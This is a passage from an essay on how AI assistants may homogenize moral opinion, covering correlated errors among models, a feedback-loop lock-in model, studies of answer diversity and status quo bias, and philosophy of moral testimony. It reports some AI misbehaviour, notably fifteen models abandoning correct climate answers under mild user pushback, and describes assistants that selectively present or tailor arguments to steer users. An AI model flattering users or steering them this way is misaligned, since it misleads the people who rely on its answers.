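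Suppose someone has no idea whether buying factory-farmed meat is wrong, and knows that an AI assistant answers questions like this correctly 80% of the time. If the assistant says it is wrong, she should be 80% confident that it is. If she then learns that 999 users have accepted the assistant's answer without question, she should still be 80% confident. If instead a second source, equally reliable and independent of the assistant, gives the same answer, her confidence should rise to about 94%, and a third such source would raise it above 98%.

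Jennifer Lackey replied in *Disagreement and Belief Dependence* (2013) that people who rely on a source seldom copy it so blindly. They may judge whether the source is trustworthy, watch for contrary evidence and be ready to drop the belief if they find any. Their agreement can then provide some additional evidence for the view, even though they got it from someone else.

Suppose instead that one user in the meat example knows something about farms. She accepts the assistant's answer 95% of the time when it is right, but only 60% of the time when it is wrong, because she sometimes notices the mistake. Her acceptance should raise confidence in the answer from 80% to about 86%. If ten users like her check separately and all accept it, confidence should rise above 99%.

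Goldman's question allows for this, since these users are more likely to agree when the answer is right. He and Lackey therefore need not disagree about the meat example. What matters in practice is how many people check and whether they check in different ways. Ten users who each ask the assistant whether it is sure have made no independent check.

### How many independent judges a crowd is worth

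Most real crowds fall between complete independence and blind copying. Statisticians measure how far people's mistakes go together by the correlation between their errors, written ρ. It is 0 when one person's error tells us nothing about another's, and 1 when everyone makes the same error. If *n* people make numerical estimates and each is equally reliable, the average of their estimates is as accurate as the average of a smaller number of fully independent people:

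effective number = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

The formula comes from comparing typical squared errors. When *n* judges are independent, the squared error of their average is 1/*n* of one judge's. When each pair of judges has an error correlation of ρ, the fraction is (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)/*n*. The effective number is how many independent judges, averaged together, would give the same typical squared error.

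Suppose 1,000 people estimate how much more a poor family would spend in a year if it stopped buying factory-farmed meat, and each estimate is typically wrong by £200.

| Correlation between errors (ρ) | Effective number of judges | Typical error of the average |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | £6 |
| 0.01 | 91 | £21 |
| 0.2 | 5 | £90 |
| 1 | 1 | £200 |

Even a correlation of 0.01, which would be hard to notice between any two people, removes more than nine-tenths of the crowd's value. A larger crowd does not solve the problem, because the effective number of independent judges cannot exceed 1/ρ, where ρ is the correlation. At a correlation of 0.2, a million people are worth only about five independent judges, so ten strangers who worked out the cost separately would do better.

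People who read the same newspaper article or ask the same assistant can give correlated answers without copying each other. If the assistant overestimates the price of free-range chicken, most of their answers will be too high, and averaging will not remove the shared error.

The exact figures apply to estimates and are only a rough guide to yes-or-no moral verdicts. The formula also measures errors from a correct answer, so it doesn't apply to questions on which people can disagree without anyone being wrong. But if there is a correct verdict about the meat, a population that relies on one source for moral advice provides much less evidence about that verdict than you would expect from its size.

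### Agreement among AI models

AI models might seem to provide the missing independent judges, because different companies build them and they often give the same moral answers. In *The Convergent Ethics of AI?*, Coleman, Neuman and colleagues (2025) asked six leading models about their moral priorities and gave them well-known ethical dilemmas. All six gave strong priority to care and fairness, and less weight to authority, loyalty and sanctity. This is compatible with the earlier finding that models from different companies weight these concerns differently, because models can rank concerns in the same order but give them different weights.

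The models' agreement that care and fairness matter most is weaker evidence for that view if their errors are correlated. If the correlation were 0.5, for example, six models would provide about as much evidence as 1.7 independent judges, and adding more models could never raise the total above two. If it were 0.8, six models would be equivalent to only 1.2 judges. Nobody can measure the actual correlation between models' moral errors directly, because that would require an agreed list of correct moral answers. The rate of agreement can't replace such a list, because models would agree whether they shared the same errors or were all right.

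The correlation is still probably high, because the companies train their models on much the same public text, and on ratings from people who may share an outlook. Any moral leaning in either will tend to appear in all the models. The psychologists Jesse Graham, Jonathan Haidt and Brian Nosek found in 2009 that political liberals rely mainly on care and fairness, while conservatives give more equal weight to all five concerns. Mostly liberal writers and raters would therefore be enough to produce the ranking that Coleman and colleagues found, whether or not it is correct.

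Some models are also directly related. Machidon and colleagues tested two models designed for Slovene, which their developers had built from Google's Gemma models. The researchers also took their moral cases unaltered from an existing collection called ETHICS, so the models' training data may have included some of these cases and their standard answers. If so, the models could agree without having worked out the answers.

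The strongest models also gave more similar reasons than people did, and not only for everyday wrongs. When judging excuses for not doing a duty, two of these models chose the same main reason 77% of the time. Two human annotators did so 63% of the time, and a human and a model did so 54% of the time, though that last figure includes weaker models. The models therefore have something in common that they do not share with people. It could equally be better moral judgement or their training, and we can't tell which from these figures.

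In 2026, an amateur researcher posted an informal experiment on an online forum to test his hypothesis that models would converge on the same values once they could reason well enough. He asked each language model 20 times to advise a mining company on whether to use an intelligent alien species as unpaid labour, telling it to reason from first principles and ignore any existing consensus. The share of answers he counted as rejecting the plan on moral grounds rose from 50% for the weakest model to 80% for one of the stronger ones. The model he ranked as most capable refused to answer in all 20 runs.

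The results would interest a moral realist, since models that reason better seem to come closer to one answer. But the author classified the answers himself, and the trend rests on four models, three of them from Meta's Llama family. Running the same model 20 times measures its consistency but does not produce 20 independent judgments. The question was also clearly about slavery, even though it described fictional aliens, and telling a model to ignore the consensus does not remove what it learned from modern writing on slavery.

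The author acknowledged that human ratings might have shaped the answers, and suggested repeating the test on models not yet adjusted using such ratings. That would remove the raters' influence, but the models would still have learned from text in which nearly everyone condemns slavery.

Agreement would be stronger evidence if the model's training had pushed it towards the opposite view. Suppose researchers trained a model only on text from slaveholding societies, leaving out abolitionist writing, and it still concluded that slavery was wrong and gave good reasons. Its agreement with us would be harder to explain by what it had read. Huemer's case is stronger for the same reason where liberal values go against people's bias towards their own group.

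Models that are not independent can still be useful, because the quality of an argument does not depend on how many models repeat it. If six assistants all say that caged hens cannot spread their wings, someone can check this by visiting a farm.

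## How a feedback loop can entrench a view without new reasons

When people all rely on one source, their agreement adds little to the evidence for a view. If the source also learns from those people, they can become more and more confident in the view even though nobody has found a new reason for it.

Suppose a woman visits a farm and concludes that the hens suffer. She tells her AI assistant, and the developer trains the next version on her conversation and many others. When she asks about hens a few months later, the new version answers that they suffer. She takes this as independent confirmation and becomes more confident, but part of what she heard was her own opinion, so she has counted one farm visit twice. If she repeats her view with more conviction, later versions will learn it from her again, and the same visit will count a third time.

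Qiu and colleagues built a mathematical model of this process and worked out when it leads to lock-in.

### The model, round by round

The model has *N* members, one AI and *N* − 1 people, who all try to estimate the same quantity, such as how much more a poor family would spend in a year if it gave up factory-farmed meat. Each round has three steps.

1. Every member makes a new observation, which is right on average but contains a random error.
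2. Every member averages their own observations so far into a private estimate.
3. Every member merges this private estimate with what they last heard from others. The result is a combined estimate, which they report. The people hear only from the AI, and the AI hears from all the people.

When members merge estimates, they give more weight to those reported as based on more observations, but discount each one by their trust in the member who reported it. The AI's trust in each person, λ₁, represents how strongly training on users' opinions changes the AI. Each person's trust in the AI is λ₂. A trust of 1 means counting the other's evidence as fully as one's own, 0.1 means counting it at a tenth of its claimed weight, and 0 means ignoring it.

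In the third step, each person mistakenly treats the AI's report as separate evidence, although it already contains her own earlier reports, and the AI makes the same mistake about each person's reports. Members never see one another's private estimates, so they cannot tell how much of what they hear is their own opinion repeated.

Qiu and colleagues show that the group locks in a wrong answer if

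(*N* − 1)λ₁λ₂ > 1

The left-hand side is the factor by which the weight of a piece of evidence changes on each round trip. The AI reports the evidence to everyone, and each person counts it at λ₂ times its weight. They all report back, and the AI counts each of these *N* − 1 reports at λ₁ times its weight and adds them up. If the factor is above 1, old evidence gains weight on every trip, and new observations soon have little effect. If it is below 1, the repeated evidence loses weight on every trip until its effect is negligible.

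When *N* is 101, there are 100 people, and 100 × 0.1 × 0.1 is exactly 1, so trust just above 0.1 in each direction is enough for lock-in. People could therefore discount what the AI tells them by almost 90% and still be locked in. The table below shows the results of the equations over 20 rounds, in which the 101 members make a total of 2,020 observations.

| Trust in each direction | (*N* − 1)λ₁λ₂ | Number of observations that would justify the AI's confidence | Long-run result |
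|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.25 | 148 | Estimates approach the truth |
| 0.1 | 1 | 1,110 | Estimates approach the truth, but members become overconfident |
| 0.2 | 4 | 12.6 million | Estimates settle on a wrong value |

At a trust of 0.2, the AI is as confident as if it had over 6,000 times more evidence than anyone collected. Qiu and colleagues also ran the equations 15 times with the factor at 0.9, and the estimates moved towards the truth. In 15 runs at 1.1, the estimates settled on a false value every time.

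The condition looks very easy to meet with millions of users, but the AI's trust in each person would probably fall as the number of users grew. Qiu and colleagues point out that a poll of 5 million people may influence a reader less than a conversation with five friends. If a developer gave all the users together only as much weight as one person's evidence, the factor would equal λ₂, and the group would lock in only if people trusted the AI more than their own observations. Nobody has measured either kind of trust as the model defines it.

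### How wrong the group ends up

In the main text, Qiu and colleagues state their theorem using the symbol for the private estimates. Taken literally, this cannot be right, because the average of a person's own observations approaches the truth whatever the AI tells her. Their proof, in the appendix, defines the error as the gap between the truth and the combined estimate, so the theorem must concern what people believe after listening to the AI. Each person's own observations still point to the right answer, but the opinions the AI feeds back outweigh them.

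The theorem also shows only that the combined estimates never reach the exact truth, and they may still end up close to it. Suppose there are 100 people, trust is 0.2 in each direction, and a single observation is typically wrong by £200. The equations then give the AI a permanent error of about £15, which might not matter much for a food budget. If every observation counted once, however, the error would fall below £3 after 50 rounds and keep shrinking.

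The greater danger is that early evidence counts for too much. In the same example, the first three rounds of observations permanently carry more than four-fifths of the weight. This does little harm if those observations were typical. But the model assumes that people's errors are random, whereas the first people to discuss a moral question with an AI may share a prejudice. The facts may also change. If farmers later gave their hens more space, the group's belief would still mostly reflect what its members saw in the first three rounds.

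As in history B of the meat example, the result is homogenization.

### If people allow for the double counting

If each person knew exactly how much of the AI's report came from her, and the AI knew how much of each person's report came from it, they could subtract those amounts and count every observation once. By pooling their evidence this way, the group's members would get closer to the truth than any of them could alone.

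In practice, nobody can trace an assistant's answer back to particular users. Both sides could instead trust each other less overall. This prevents lock-in if it brings the factor below 1, but it also wastes evidence. With trust set at 0.05, the AI's confidence after 20 rounds reflects only about 148 of the 2,020 observations.

Because the condition depends on the product of the two kinds of trust, either side can prevent lock-in alone. If 100 users each trust the assistant at 0.2, the developer can keep the factor below 1 by holding the AI's trust in each user below 0.05. The users can do the same by trusting the assistant less, but they would all have to do this together, since one cautious person among 100 hardly changes the total.

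Qiu and colleagues show that lock-in can also happen when people differ in how much they trust the AI and when trust changes slowly. They leave out forces that could counteract lock-in, such as fact-checking and abilities an AI acquires without learning from people, and call the effect of these forces an open question.

### A simulated population

To see whether something similar happens with opinions expressed in words, Qiu and colleagues used a small language model, GPT-4.1 nano, to play 100 people. The same model played an authority whom these people consulted. The topics came from r/ChangeMyView, an online forum where people post an opinion and invite others to change it. They were:

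- whether public discussion had become stupider since Donald Trump's election in 2016
- whether population decline is good for future young people
- whether *Citizens United*, a US Supreme Court ruling on political spending, was the worst thing to happen to American politics
- whether Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg failed her own ideals by staying on that court after a second cancer diagnosis.

In each round, an agent told the authority its opinion. The authority, which also saw opinions from the rest of the group, replied with its own view. The agent then stated an updated opinion in fewer than ten words. A larger model scored every opinion from 0 to 1 by where it fell between two extreme positions.

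On the topic of Ginsburg, opinions began in two clusters with an average near 0.5, and after 200 rounds almost all were near 0.9. On every topic, across eight runs, the group ended near 0.1 or 0.9. The published transcripts include a clear case of double counting. One agent thought that Ginsburg's decision to stay was selfish, and the authority repeated the agent's sentence back to it. The agent then cited "the authority's confirmation" and adopted the stronger view that she had failed her ideals.

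Some of this result comes from the instructions. Qiu and colleagues told the agents that the authority was an expert and forbade them to call the issue complex. The agents had to take an unambiguous stance, which would push opinions away from the middle even without a loop. The authority also had to choose one existing opinion instead of finding a compromise.

Another problem is that one language model, GPT-4.1 nano, played every part. If it leans towards a favourable view of Ginsburg, both the agents and the authority would drift that way, whether or not the authority learned from the agents. Repeating the simulation with an authority that never saw the agents' opinions would help separate the effect of the loop from the model's own leaning. The simulation shows that a loop can accompany convergence on an extreme view, but not how much of the convergence the loop caused.

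### Signs of the loop in real conversations

Qiu and colleagues then searched for the loop in WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 through a third-party website over about a year. They used a language model to list the concepts in each conversation, such as "climate change", and grouped about 5.4 million of them into a tree in which related concepts share a branch. They focused on the 2.5% of concepts most closely connected with morality, politics or religion. Their main measure of diversity is based on how far apart two randomly chosen concepts are in the tree. It ranges from 0, if users mention only one concept, to 1, if all their concepts are unrelated.

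If the loop exists, users' messages should become less diverse over time. The trend in diversity should also turn downwards whenever OpenAI replaces a model version with one trained on newer human data.

The evidence for the first prediction was mixed. Among concepts related to values, diversity fell in conversations with GPT-4 but rose in conversations with GPT-3.5. The evidence for the second prediction was stronger. On the main measure, the trend in diversity turned downwards at all three version changes that Qiu and colleagues could examine, though for the last one, four of the five other measures showed no significant change. When they followed the most active 1% of users individually and allowed for differences in language, timing and habits, all six measures suggested that version changes reduced diversity, but only two of the results were statistically significant.

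A new version of a chatbot differs from the old one in many ways besides having learned from more recent users. If it writes better code, for example, people may ask it about code more often and about other things less. Qiu and colleagues say they don't know why the drops occurred and treat the results as early evidence. They also had to assume that these users resembled ChatGPT users in general, because OpenAI may never have trained on these particular conversations.

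Even if the loop did cause the drops, the diversity of concepts can fall while moral opinions remain as diverse as before. If 500 people ask for help with an essay against factory farming and another 500 ask for help defending it, both groups will mention animal welfare, food prices and farmers' incomes, so the measure will show little diversity even though the groups disagree. The measure might not change if all the defenders switched sides, and it would rise if everybody agreed about farming and went on to discuss schools, taxes and marriage. The WildChat results suggest at most that the range of subjects people raised became narrower.

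### Narrower answers than a web search

Lock-in would also become more likely if chatbots exposed people to fewer ideas than other sources do. In *What and Whose Knowledge?*, Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025) tested whether they do, using 27 language models. They asked each model about 155 topics, including democracy, nuclear weapons and historical events in 12 countries. They asked about each topic in 200 ways, for instance by requesting an essay or a summary. They then used other language models to split the 1.7 million answers into about 70 million separate claims and to group claims that meant the same thing.

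They then calculated how many equally common claims would give the same diversity. A system that made four claims equally often would score 4, while one that made a single claim 97% of the time and three others 1% of the time each would score about 1.2. For comparison, they applied the same method to the first 40 Google results for each topic.

Every model scored lower on diversity than the search results. GPT-5, the most diverse model, averaged 2,621 against 3,110 for search, so search was at least 18.7% more diverse than any model. University of Copenhagen's *AI chatbots give us a narrow slice of knowledge* (2026), a press release about the study, reports this gap as "18.7 per cent less varied", but the same scores imply that GPT-5 was about 16% less diverse than search. Claims in the models' answers also matched English Wikipedia better than the local-language version for five of the eight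 countries the researchers compared, and matched the local-language version better for none.

More encouragingly, newer models gave more diverse answers than older ones in every family except Alibaba's Qwen, with the largest gains in GPT-5 and Google's Gemma 3. We would expect the opposite if feedback from users were already narrowing what models learn, and Wright and colleagues present the trend as evidence that knowledge is not already collapsing. It does not rule out a feedback loop, since developers may have made other improvements that outweighed the loop's effect.

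The comparison with search also covers what is available rather than what people read. Few users ask a chatbot about democracy in 200 ways or read 40 web pages about it. The study counted claims about the world, so an answer could contain many different claims about pornography and still reach the usual moral conclusion.

Whether narrow answers are a fault depends on the question. In *On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models*, Kirsten, Krämer and Zafar (2026) found that leading models often gave the same few standard answers to questions with many valid ones. If a user asked how to care for an elderly parent, for example, this would hide good options.

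### Style narrows while content survives

Better evidence of narrowing among people themselves comes from their writing. *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues, 2025; also published in *Nature Human Behaviour*) examined more than 880,000 texts. It measured how much writers differed in the complexity of their prose before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, using Reddit stories, local news articles and abstracts of computer science papers. Some of the researchers also wrote the earlier review of how language models narrow expression.

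The differences shrank after ChatGPT's release in the stories, the abstracts and local news. For the stories and the abstracts, growth in AI-written text also predicted the later shrinkage. It was not a significant predictor for local news, possibly because editors already impose a common style. In the abstracts, the differences were already shrinking before ChatGPT existed.

To isolate the effect of AI, the researchers also ran an experiment in which three language models polished texts written before ChatGPT, following neutral instructions. This reduced the variation in complexity by 21% to 50%, depending on the texts and the model. But the content changed little, and 87% of the rewritten texts scored above 0.95 for similarity in meaning to their originals, where 1 is the highest score.

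People can start to sound alike while still saying different things. If a campaigner and a farmer both ask an assistant to polish their letters about hens, the letters will probably be similar in style but still express opposing opinions. However, Sourati and colleagues compared each text with its own rewritten version. If a model made a small change to every letter, such as replacing "cruel" with "unkind", it would barely affect any single score but could soften the moral language of a whole population.

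AI may also be continuing an older trend. *Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?* (2026) tested how well software could guess scientific authors' native languages from their English. The software's accuracy score fell by 10 to 12 percentage points between the earliest papers and the most recent. Most of the fall came with the spread of better machine translation around 2016, and the further fall after large language models arrived was not statistically significant.

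### A preference for whatever is already in place

The loop strengthens views that are already common. *Large language models exhibit status quo bias in climate-relevant advice*, by Seth Wynes, Aarya Shah and Victoria Milardović of the University of Waterloo in Canada, reports a different tendency that could also entrench those views. ScholarPeer's *Chatbots Lean Toward the Status Quo* (2026) describes the paper.

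The researchers wrote 24 policy dilemmas in which cutting emissions conflicted with animal welfare, biodiversity, consumer freedom or equality. For each dilemma, they varied the size of the trade-off from 1% to 100% and presented the plan once as new and once as already in force. In one example, a political adviser asked whether to make wind turbines pause while birds migrate, which would reduce the turbines' emissions savings by 1%. The chatbot advised against introducing the pause. When the adviser asked whether to repeal an existing pause, the same chatbot advised keeping it.

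Across 28,800 answers, six chatbots recommended going ahead with a plan about 70% of the time when it was already in force and about 34% of the time when it was new. On average, the odds of that recommendation were 7.5 times higher for an existing plan. Only 6.2% of the variation depended on which chatbot answered, so switching to another would not help much. According to Anthropocene Magazine's *How AI chatbots may be talking people out of climate action* (2026), the bias appeared whether the existing policy was good or bad for the climate.

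If an AI assistant favors whichever policy a government happened to adopt first, that bias is very close to the definition of homogenization. Someone who asked such an assistant about British colonial slavery in 1830 might have heard a case for keeping it, and in 1840 a case for keeping emancipation. So the same bias can obstruct moral progress and later protect it. Caution about change is still often reasonable, because people know more about how an existing policy works than about an untried one.

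Wynes and his colleagues tested what chatbots recommend but did not check whether anyone follows the advice. They found no clear bias in advice on recipes and home heating. Their dilemmas were all about climate, but PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* reports a similar pattern in moral dilemmas more generally, where language models endorsed inaction more often than people did, even when acting might have helped more people.

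Nobody has shown why chatbots favour existing policies. *Greener Than Humans?* (2026) describes a concern that models trained mainly on historical data reproduce established views. If that is the cause, the bias could reinforce itself. Officials who followed chatbots' advice would leave a policy in place, people would write about it as normal, and developers would train the next models on that writing.

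### What makes the loop stronger or weaker

In the model of Qiu and colleagues, lock-in depends partly on how many people share an assistant. With 100 people, trust of 0.2 in each direction and one assistant, the factor is 4, which is above the threshold. If the same people split equally among five assistants, and each assistant learns only from its own 20 users, the factor is 0.8 and no group locks in. With two assistants the factor is 2, so both groups lock in, but probably on different answers. If the answers differ, anyone who compares them can see that at least one is wrong. Having several real companies provides less protection, because they train on much the same public text and their strongest models already agree on most moral verdicts.

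Personalisation is the extreme case of this division, with one assistant per person. Qiu and colleagues argue that this only replaces one large echo chamber with many small ones. In their model, though, the small ones form less easily. With a single user the factor is λ₁λ₂, so an echo chamber forms only if, on average, the person and the assistant trust each other more than they trust their own evidence.

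An assistant designed to please could entrench a user's view while giving her few or no new reasons for it. IBTimes UK's *All 15 AI Models Eventually Agreed with False Climate Claims* describes a University College London study for UNESCO in which 15 models answered questions about climate science and then faced users who disputed correct answers. All 15 eventually gave in, and eight in ten of the answers that changed from right to wrong did so at the first mild objection. Someone who uses such an assistant may become very sure of a view that she brought to it. Her neighbour may become equally sure of a different view, so personalisation could entrench opinions without making them converge across the population.

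The way developers use human judgements also affects the loop. *Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?* (2023) compared people who wrote essays alone, with GPT-3, or with InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI adjusted using human ratings. Essays written with InstructGPT were more alike, but GPT-3 had no significant effect, even though it contributed a similar amount of text. This suggests that training on ratings, rather than AI assistance itself, causes much of the narrowing. Developers can weaken this part of the loop by relying less on users' reactions, as Anthropic did when it graded relationship advice against written principles, although any mistake in such principles would reach every user.

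Evidence from outside the loop works against it. Wright and colleagues found that smaller models gave more diverse answers than larger ones, and that models gave more diverse answers when they could consult web pages. They warn that the benefit of web access could disappear if AI-written text came to dominate the web, because the assistant would then be retrieving earlier answers as if they were new sources.

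Conversation between people could raise or lower the risk of lock-in. Qiu and colleagues assume that the people in their model never talk to one another. Adding conversations to the equations can only raise the risk, because each one gives old evidence another way to return. But people in the model exchange only an estimate and a level of confidence. Real people can also explain their reasons, report something they saw on a farm last week, or admit that they got their opinion from the same assistant.

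## What it means to converge through reasons

A feedback loop that counts one farm visit many times is easy to classify, because it makes people more confident without giving them new evidence. Most influence is harder to classify. An AI assistant may give users good arguments along with its verdict, or a well-founded verdict with no arguments. People sometimes change for the better only because they feel ashamed. There are at least three ways to separate good convergence from homogenization in such cases.

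- The outcome account: convergence is good if the view that people reach is correct.
- The history account: convergence is good if people changed their minds because they grasped considerations that bear on whether the view is correct.
- The counterfactual account: convergence is good if people would have reached a different view had those considerations pointed elsewhere.

### The three histories in 200 towns

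Suppose, for illustration, that buying factory-farmed meat is wrong if the hens suffer and acceptable if they live well. Imagine 100 towns with cruel farms and 100 with decent ones. In every town, 90% of people come to agree on one answer or the other. The table gives invented numbers for how many towns of each kind agree that buying the meat is wrong.

| How people change their minds | Cruel farms (100 towns) | Decent farms (100 towns) | Towns with the correct view |
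|---|---|---|---|
| History A: they weigh arguments and visit farms | 85 | 15 | 170 |
| History B: the loop amplifies whichever way the first raters leaned | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| History C: they defer to an assistant whose answer depends on how farms treat hens | 90 | 10 | 180 |
| History C: they defer to an assistant that always calls it wrong | 100 | 100 | 100 |

On the outcome account, a town succeeds if its people have the right answer, however they got it. History B therefore succeeds in half the towns. Only someone who already knows which farms are cruel can sort the towns by this standard, so a resident who is still trying to find that out can't use it.

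On the history account, history A is good in all 200 towns, including the 30 where people weighed the right considerations but drew the wrong conclusion. Histories B and C are never good, because nobody in them grasps a reason.

We apply the counterfactual account by comparing the two columns of farms. In history A, the treatment of the hens makes a large difference to what people end up thinking, and in history B it makes none. In history C, users who defer accept whatever the assistant tells them, so they respond to the hens' suffering only if the assistant's answer does. If it does, their agreement depends indirectly on how the hens are treated. If the developer fixed the answer in advance, nothing about the hens could have changed the result, and the towns with cruel farms are right by luck.

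The history and counterfactual accounts therefore disagree about people who defer to an assistant that tracks the facts. These people have not converged through reasons, because they grasp no reasons for their view. Whether they count as homogenized depends on how far back we trace the cause of their agreement. Their trust alone would have led them to agree on the opposite view just as easily, but their trust combined with the assistant's sensitivity to the facts would not.

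The example varies the farms and keeps the moral principle fixed because it seems that basic principles could not have been different. If it is wrong to make animals suffer for cheap meat, it is wrong in every possible town where hens suffer just as much for the same gain. To find out how people came to accept such a principle, we have to vary the arguments. We can ask whether they would have rejected it if the case for it had been poor, or accepted the opposite if someone had argued for that equally well. The chatbot that moved 53 people's moral ratings in whichever direction the experimenters chose fails this version of the test.

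### Knowing that something is wrong and understanding why

In *Moral Testimony*, Alison Hills (2013) explains what people in history C lack. She discusses "pure moral testimony", in which someone says that an act is wrong and gives no reasons. Many people find it odd to ask a friend whether it is wrong to eat hens and simply believe her answer, though few find it odd to do the same when the question is whether hens can feel pain.

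Hills thinks the difference lies in understanding. Suppose that buying the meat is wrong because the hens suffer. Someone who understands why it is wrong can usually do six things:

1. follow the explanation when somebody else gives it
2. explain it in her own words
3. work out from the hens' suffering that buying the meat is wrong
4. work out the answer in a similar case, such as farmed fish
5. give the right reason when somebody tells her that buying the meat is wrong
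6. give the right reason when somebody tells her the answer in a similar case.

These are abilities, so people mostly have to develop them through practice. Someone in history C may have none of them, even though she has the right answer. Hills's standard is also stricter than the history account, because nobody can understand why something is wrong if it is not wrong. The careful people in the 30 mistaken towns therefore lack moral understanding too.

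Understanding helps people judge new cases correctly, and Hills thinks it also affects the moral worth of their actions. Kant compared two shopkeepers who both give correct change, one out of duty and one out of self-interest, and thought that only the first shopkeeper's action had moral worth. Hills considers a shopkeeper who gives correct change only because someone told him it was right. He may mean well, but he is not acting on the reasons that make it right, so in her view he does the right thing but earns no moral credit.

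She does not conclude that everybody should work everything out alone. Someone with poor judgement may do better to find a person who can tell him what to do, though he still falls short of an ideal.

According to Hills, the philosopher Robert Howell thinks the problem with taking moral beliefs from others lies in people's characters. Someone who learns from another person that she ought to help the needy may feel no urge to help them, and the belief may be unconnected to her other beliefs. Hills replies that beliefs people reach by intuition can be just as isolated, and that someone could start by trusting a reliable adviser and develop the feelings and connections later.

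### The case for deferring

Paulina Sliwa's *In defense of moral testimony* (2012) argues that relying on others for moral beliefs is no more suspect than relying on them for other beliefs. In one example, a couple is planning a wedding, and the bride's parents have offered what they can, which is less than half the cost. The couple wonders whether it would be fair to ask the groom's richer parents for more. Because they would gain if the answer is yes, their judgment may be biased even if they think harder. A trusted friend with nothing at stake is better placed to judge.

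Some people are also better at making certain moral distinctions, just as experienced doctors are better at reading X-rays. A student from a minority group may recognise that a remark is racist when her classmates consider it merely distasteful. If they trust her judgement, they will avoid some wrongs and may learn to see the difference themselves.

Sliwa thinks something other than the deference is wrong in the examples that make moral deference look bad. A man who phones a friend to ask whether he should ruin his suit to save a drowning child is disturbing because he doesn't already know the answer. Since he doesn't, he should certainly take his friend's advice.

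David Enoch's *Moral Deference* argues that people have a duty, other things being equal, to minimise their risk of acting wrongly, and that this sometimes requires them to defer to a moral expert. Suppose a hospital manager makes 100 decisions about which patients to treat first. She would wrong somebody in 30 of them, and a reliable adviser would do so in 10. If she insists on judging for herself, she will wrong somebody in 20 more decisions than if she deferred to the adviser.

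Enoch accepts that moral deference still feels wrong. He thinks this is because we expect moral judgements to come with feelings about the particular person or act. A man who saves a child only because a friend told him to seems to care more about doing whatever is right than about the child.

*Testimony and moral understanding* (2013), a philosophy blog post, points out that although advice gives people only knowledge, they would not necessarily understand more if they ignored it.

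These arguments count against the history account, on which the reliable adviser's users never converge well. But Sliwa's defence does not extend to the meat example. She discusses Eleanor, who asks a trustworthy friend whether eating meat is wrong and adopts the friend's answer. Sliwa thinks this is a mistake, because thoughtful and well-informed people disagree about meat. If Eleanor had asked another equally trustworthy friend, she might have formed the opposite belief. In effect, Sliwa applies the counterfactual account to one person.

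People who consult an AI assistant on a disputed question are in the same position, unless they can tell that it is reliable on that question. Deference is therefore easiest to justify where nearly everybody already agrees, which is also where people least need advice. In *Epistemic Deference to AI*, Lange (2025) accepts that some AI systems are reliable enough to count as authorities, but wants users to treat their answers as one reason among others and not as replacements for their own judgement. A user who follows this advice may notice when an answer conflicts with what she has seen on a farm. The advice is less useful to the engaged couple, because they distrust their own judgement.

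A reliable adviser can also become unreliable. If a developer retrained a good assistant badly, users who only deferred to it would follow it into error, while people who had visited farms would have grounds to object. Even when their view is true, users who only defer hold it as a prejudice, in Mill's sense. The counterfactual account can explain part of what Hills values, because understanding gives a population another way to respond to reasons, one that still works when the adviser fails.

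### Advisers that make people think

If an adviser offers reasons as well as verdicts, its users need not choose between deferring to it and working everything out alone. In *Rage against the authority machines*, Landes, Voinea and Uszkai (2024) distinguish deference from what they call learning by inspiration. If Rahij tells Sonja that it is raining and she believes him, she defers to him. If he points at the window and she looks, she learns by inspiration, because she now knows for herself that it is raining.

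They apply the distinction to AI moral advisers. An "authority machine" tells a user to order the vegan pizza. An "inspiration machine" might ask her why she would choose it over the steak, or set out a common argument for the steak so that she can examine it. They prefer inspiration for three reasons. People have to achieve understanding for themselves, even if others help. People also owe it to their community to use their own moral judgement, because someone who always defers benefits from other people's moral thinking without contributing any. Finally, virtue takes practice. If an authority machine broke down, its users would be no more virtuous than before, like drivers who have always followed a navigation app and never learned the way.

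Landes and colleagues define moral enhancement as an improvement in people's motives, so they can dismiss mere obedience almost by definition. A woman married to one of the 100 husbands who think it is permissible to force their wives to have sex might care more about what he does than why. Their argument shows that authority machines fail to improve their users' motives, but it doesn't consider how other people may benefit from the users' obedience.

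Users may also treat an inspiration machine as an authority. In *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* (Landes, Francis and Everett, 2026), participants interacted with a language model that defended its moral recommendation with good reasons, no reasons or absurd ones. Good reasons were no more persuasive than no reasons, though absurd reasons may have made participants less willing to accept the advice. A population that behaved like this would fall between histories A and C, because it would sometimes reject advice with a ridiculous defence but would not favour advice with a strong defence over advice with none.

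### Sound arguments from a biased selector

People can learn by inspiration even if the source is insincere. In another example from Landes and colleagues, Rahij and Sonja have a running joke that the statistics in each other's latest paper are wrong. One day the joke makes Sonja think about her draft and realise that it does contain a mistake. Landes and colleagues conclude that people can learn moral truths from AI without worrying about its intentions or expertise, because they judge each idea for themselves.

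This is true of a single idea, but a series of ideas can mislead even if each is sound. Suppose Sonja's paper estimates how well a drug works and contains ten mistakes of similar size. Five make the drug look better than it is and five make it look worse, so they roughly cancel out. A colleague who wants the drug to fail points out only the five that make it look better. Sonja checks each one, sees that he is right and corrects it. She has relied on her own judgement throughout, but her estimate is now less accurate than when she started.

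An AI assistant with a house view could mislead people about meat in the same way, by describing the cages accurately but never mentioning what higher food prices would do to poor households. Its users could follow the argument, explain it and apply it to fish farms. On the history account, their convergence is good. On the counterfactual account it is homogenization, because an assistant with the opposite house view could have led them to the opposite conclusion by accurately describing only the effect on food bills.

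Every adviser has to leave some considerations out, since nobody has time to hear them all. A biology teacher omits most of what biologists have written, but we trust her selection because it would change if the evidence changed. A defender of the history account could therefore require people to grasp a fair selection of the relevant considerations. But to decide whether a selection is fair, we have to ask whether it would have favoured the other side if the balance of considerations had, which is the test the counterfactual account uses.

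### A persuader that tailors its arguments

An AI system that knows its users well could choose a different argument for each of them. It might talk to a churchgoer about caring for God's creatures, to a parent about antibiotic resistance and to an angler about polluted rivers. Everything it tells them is true and relevant, and each changes their mind because of it.

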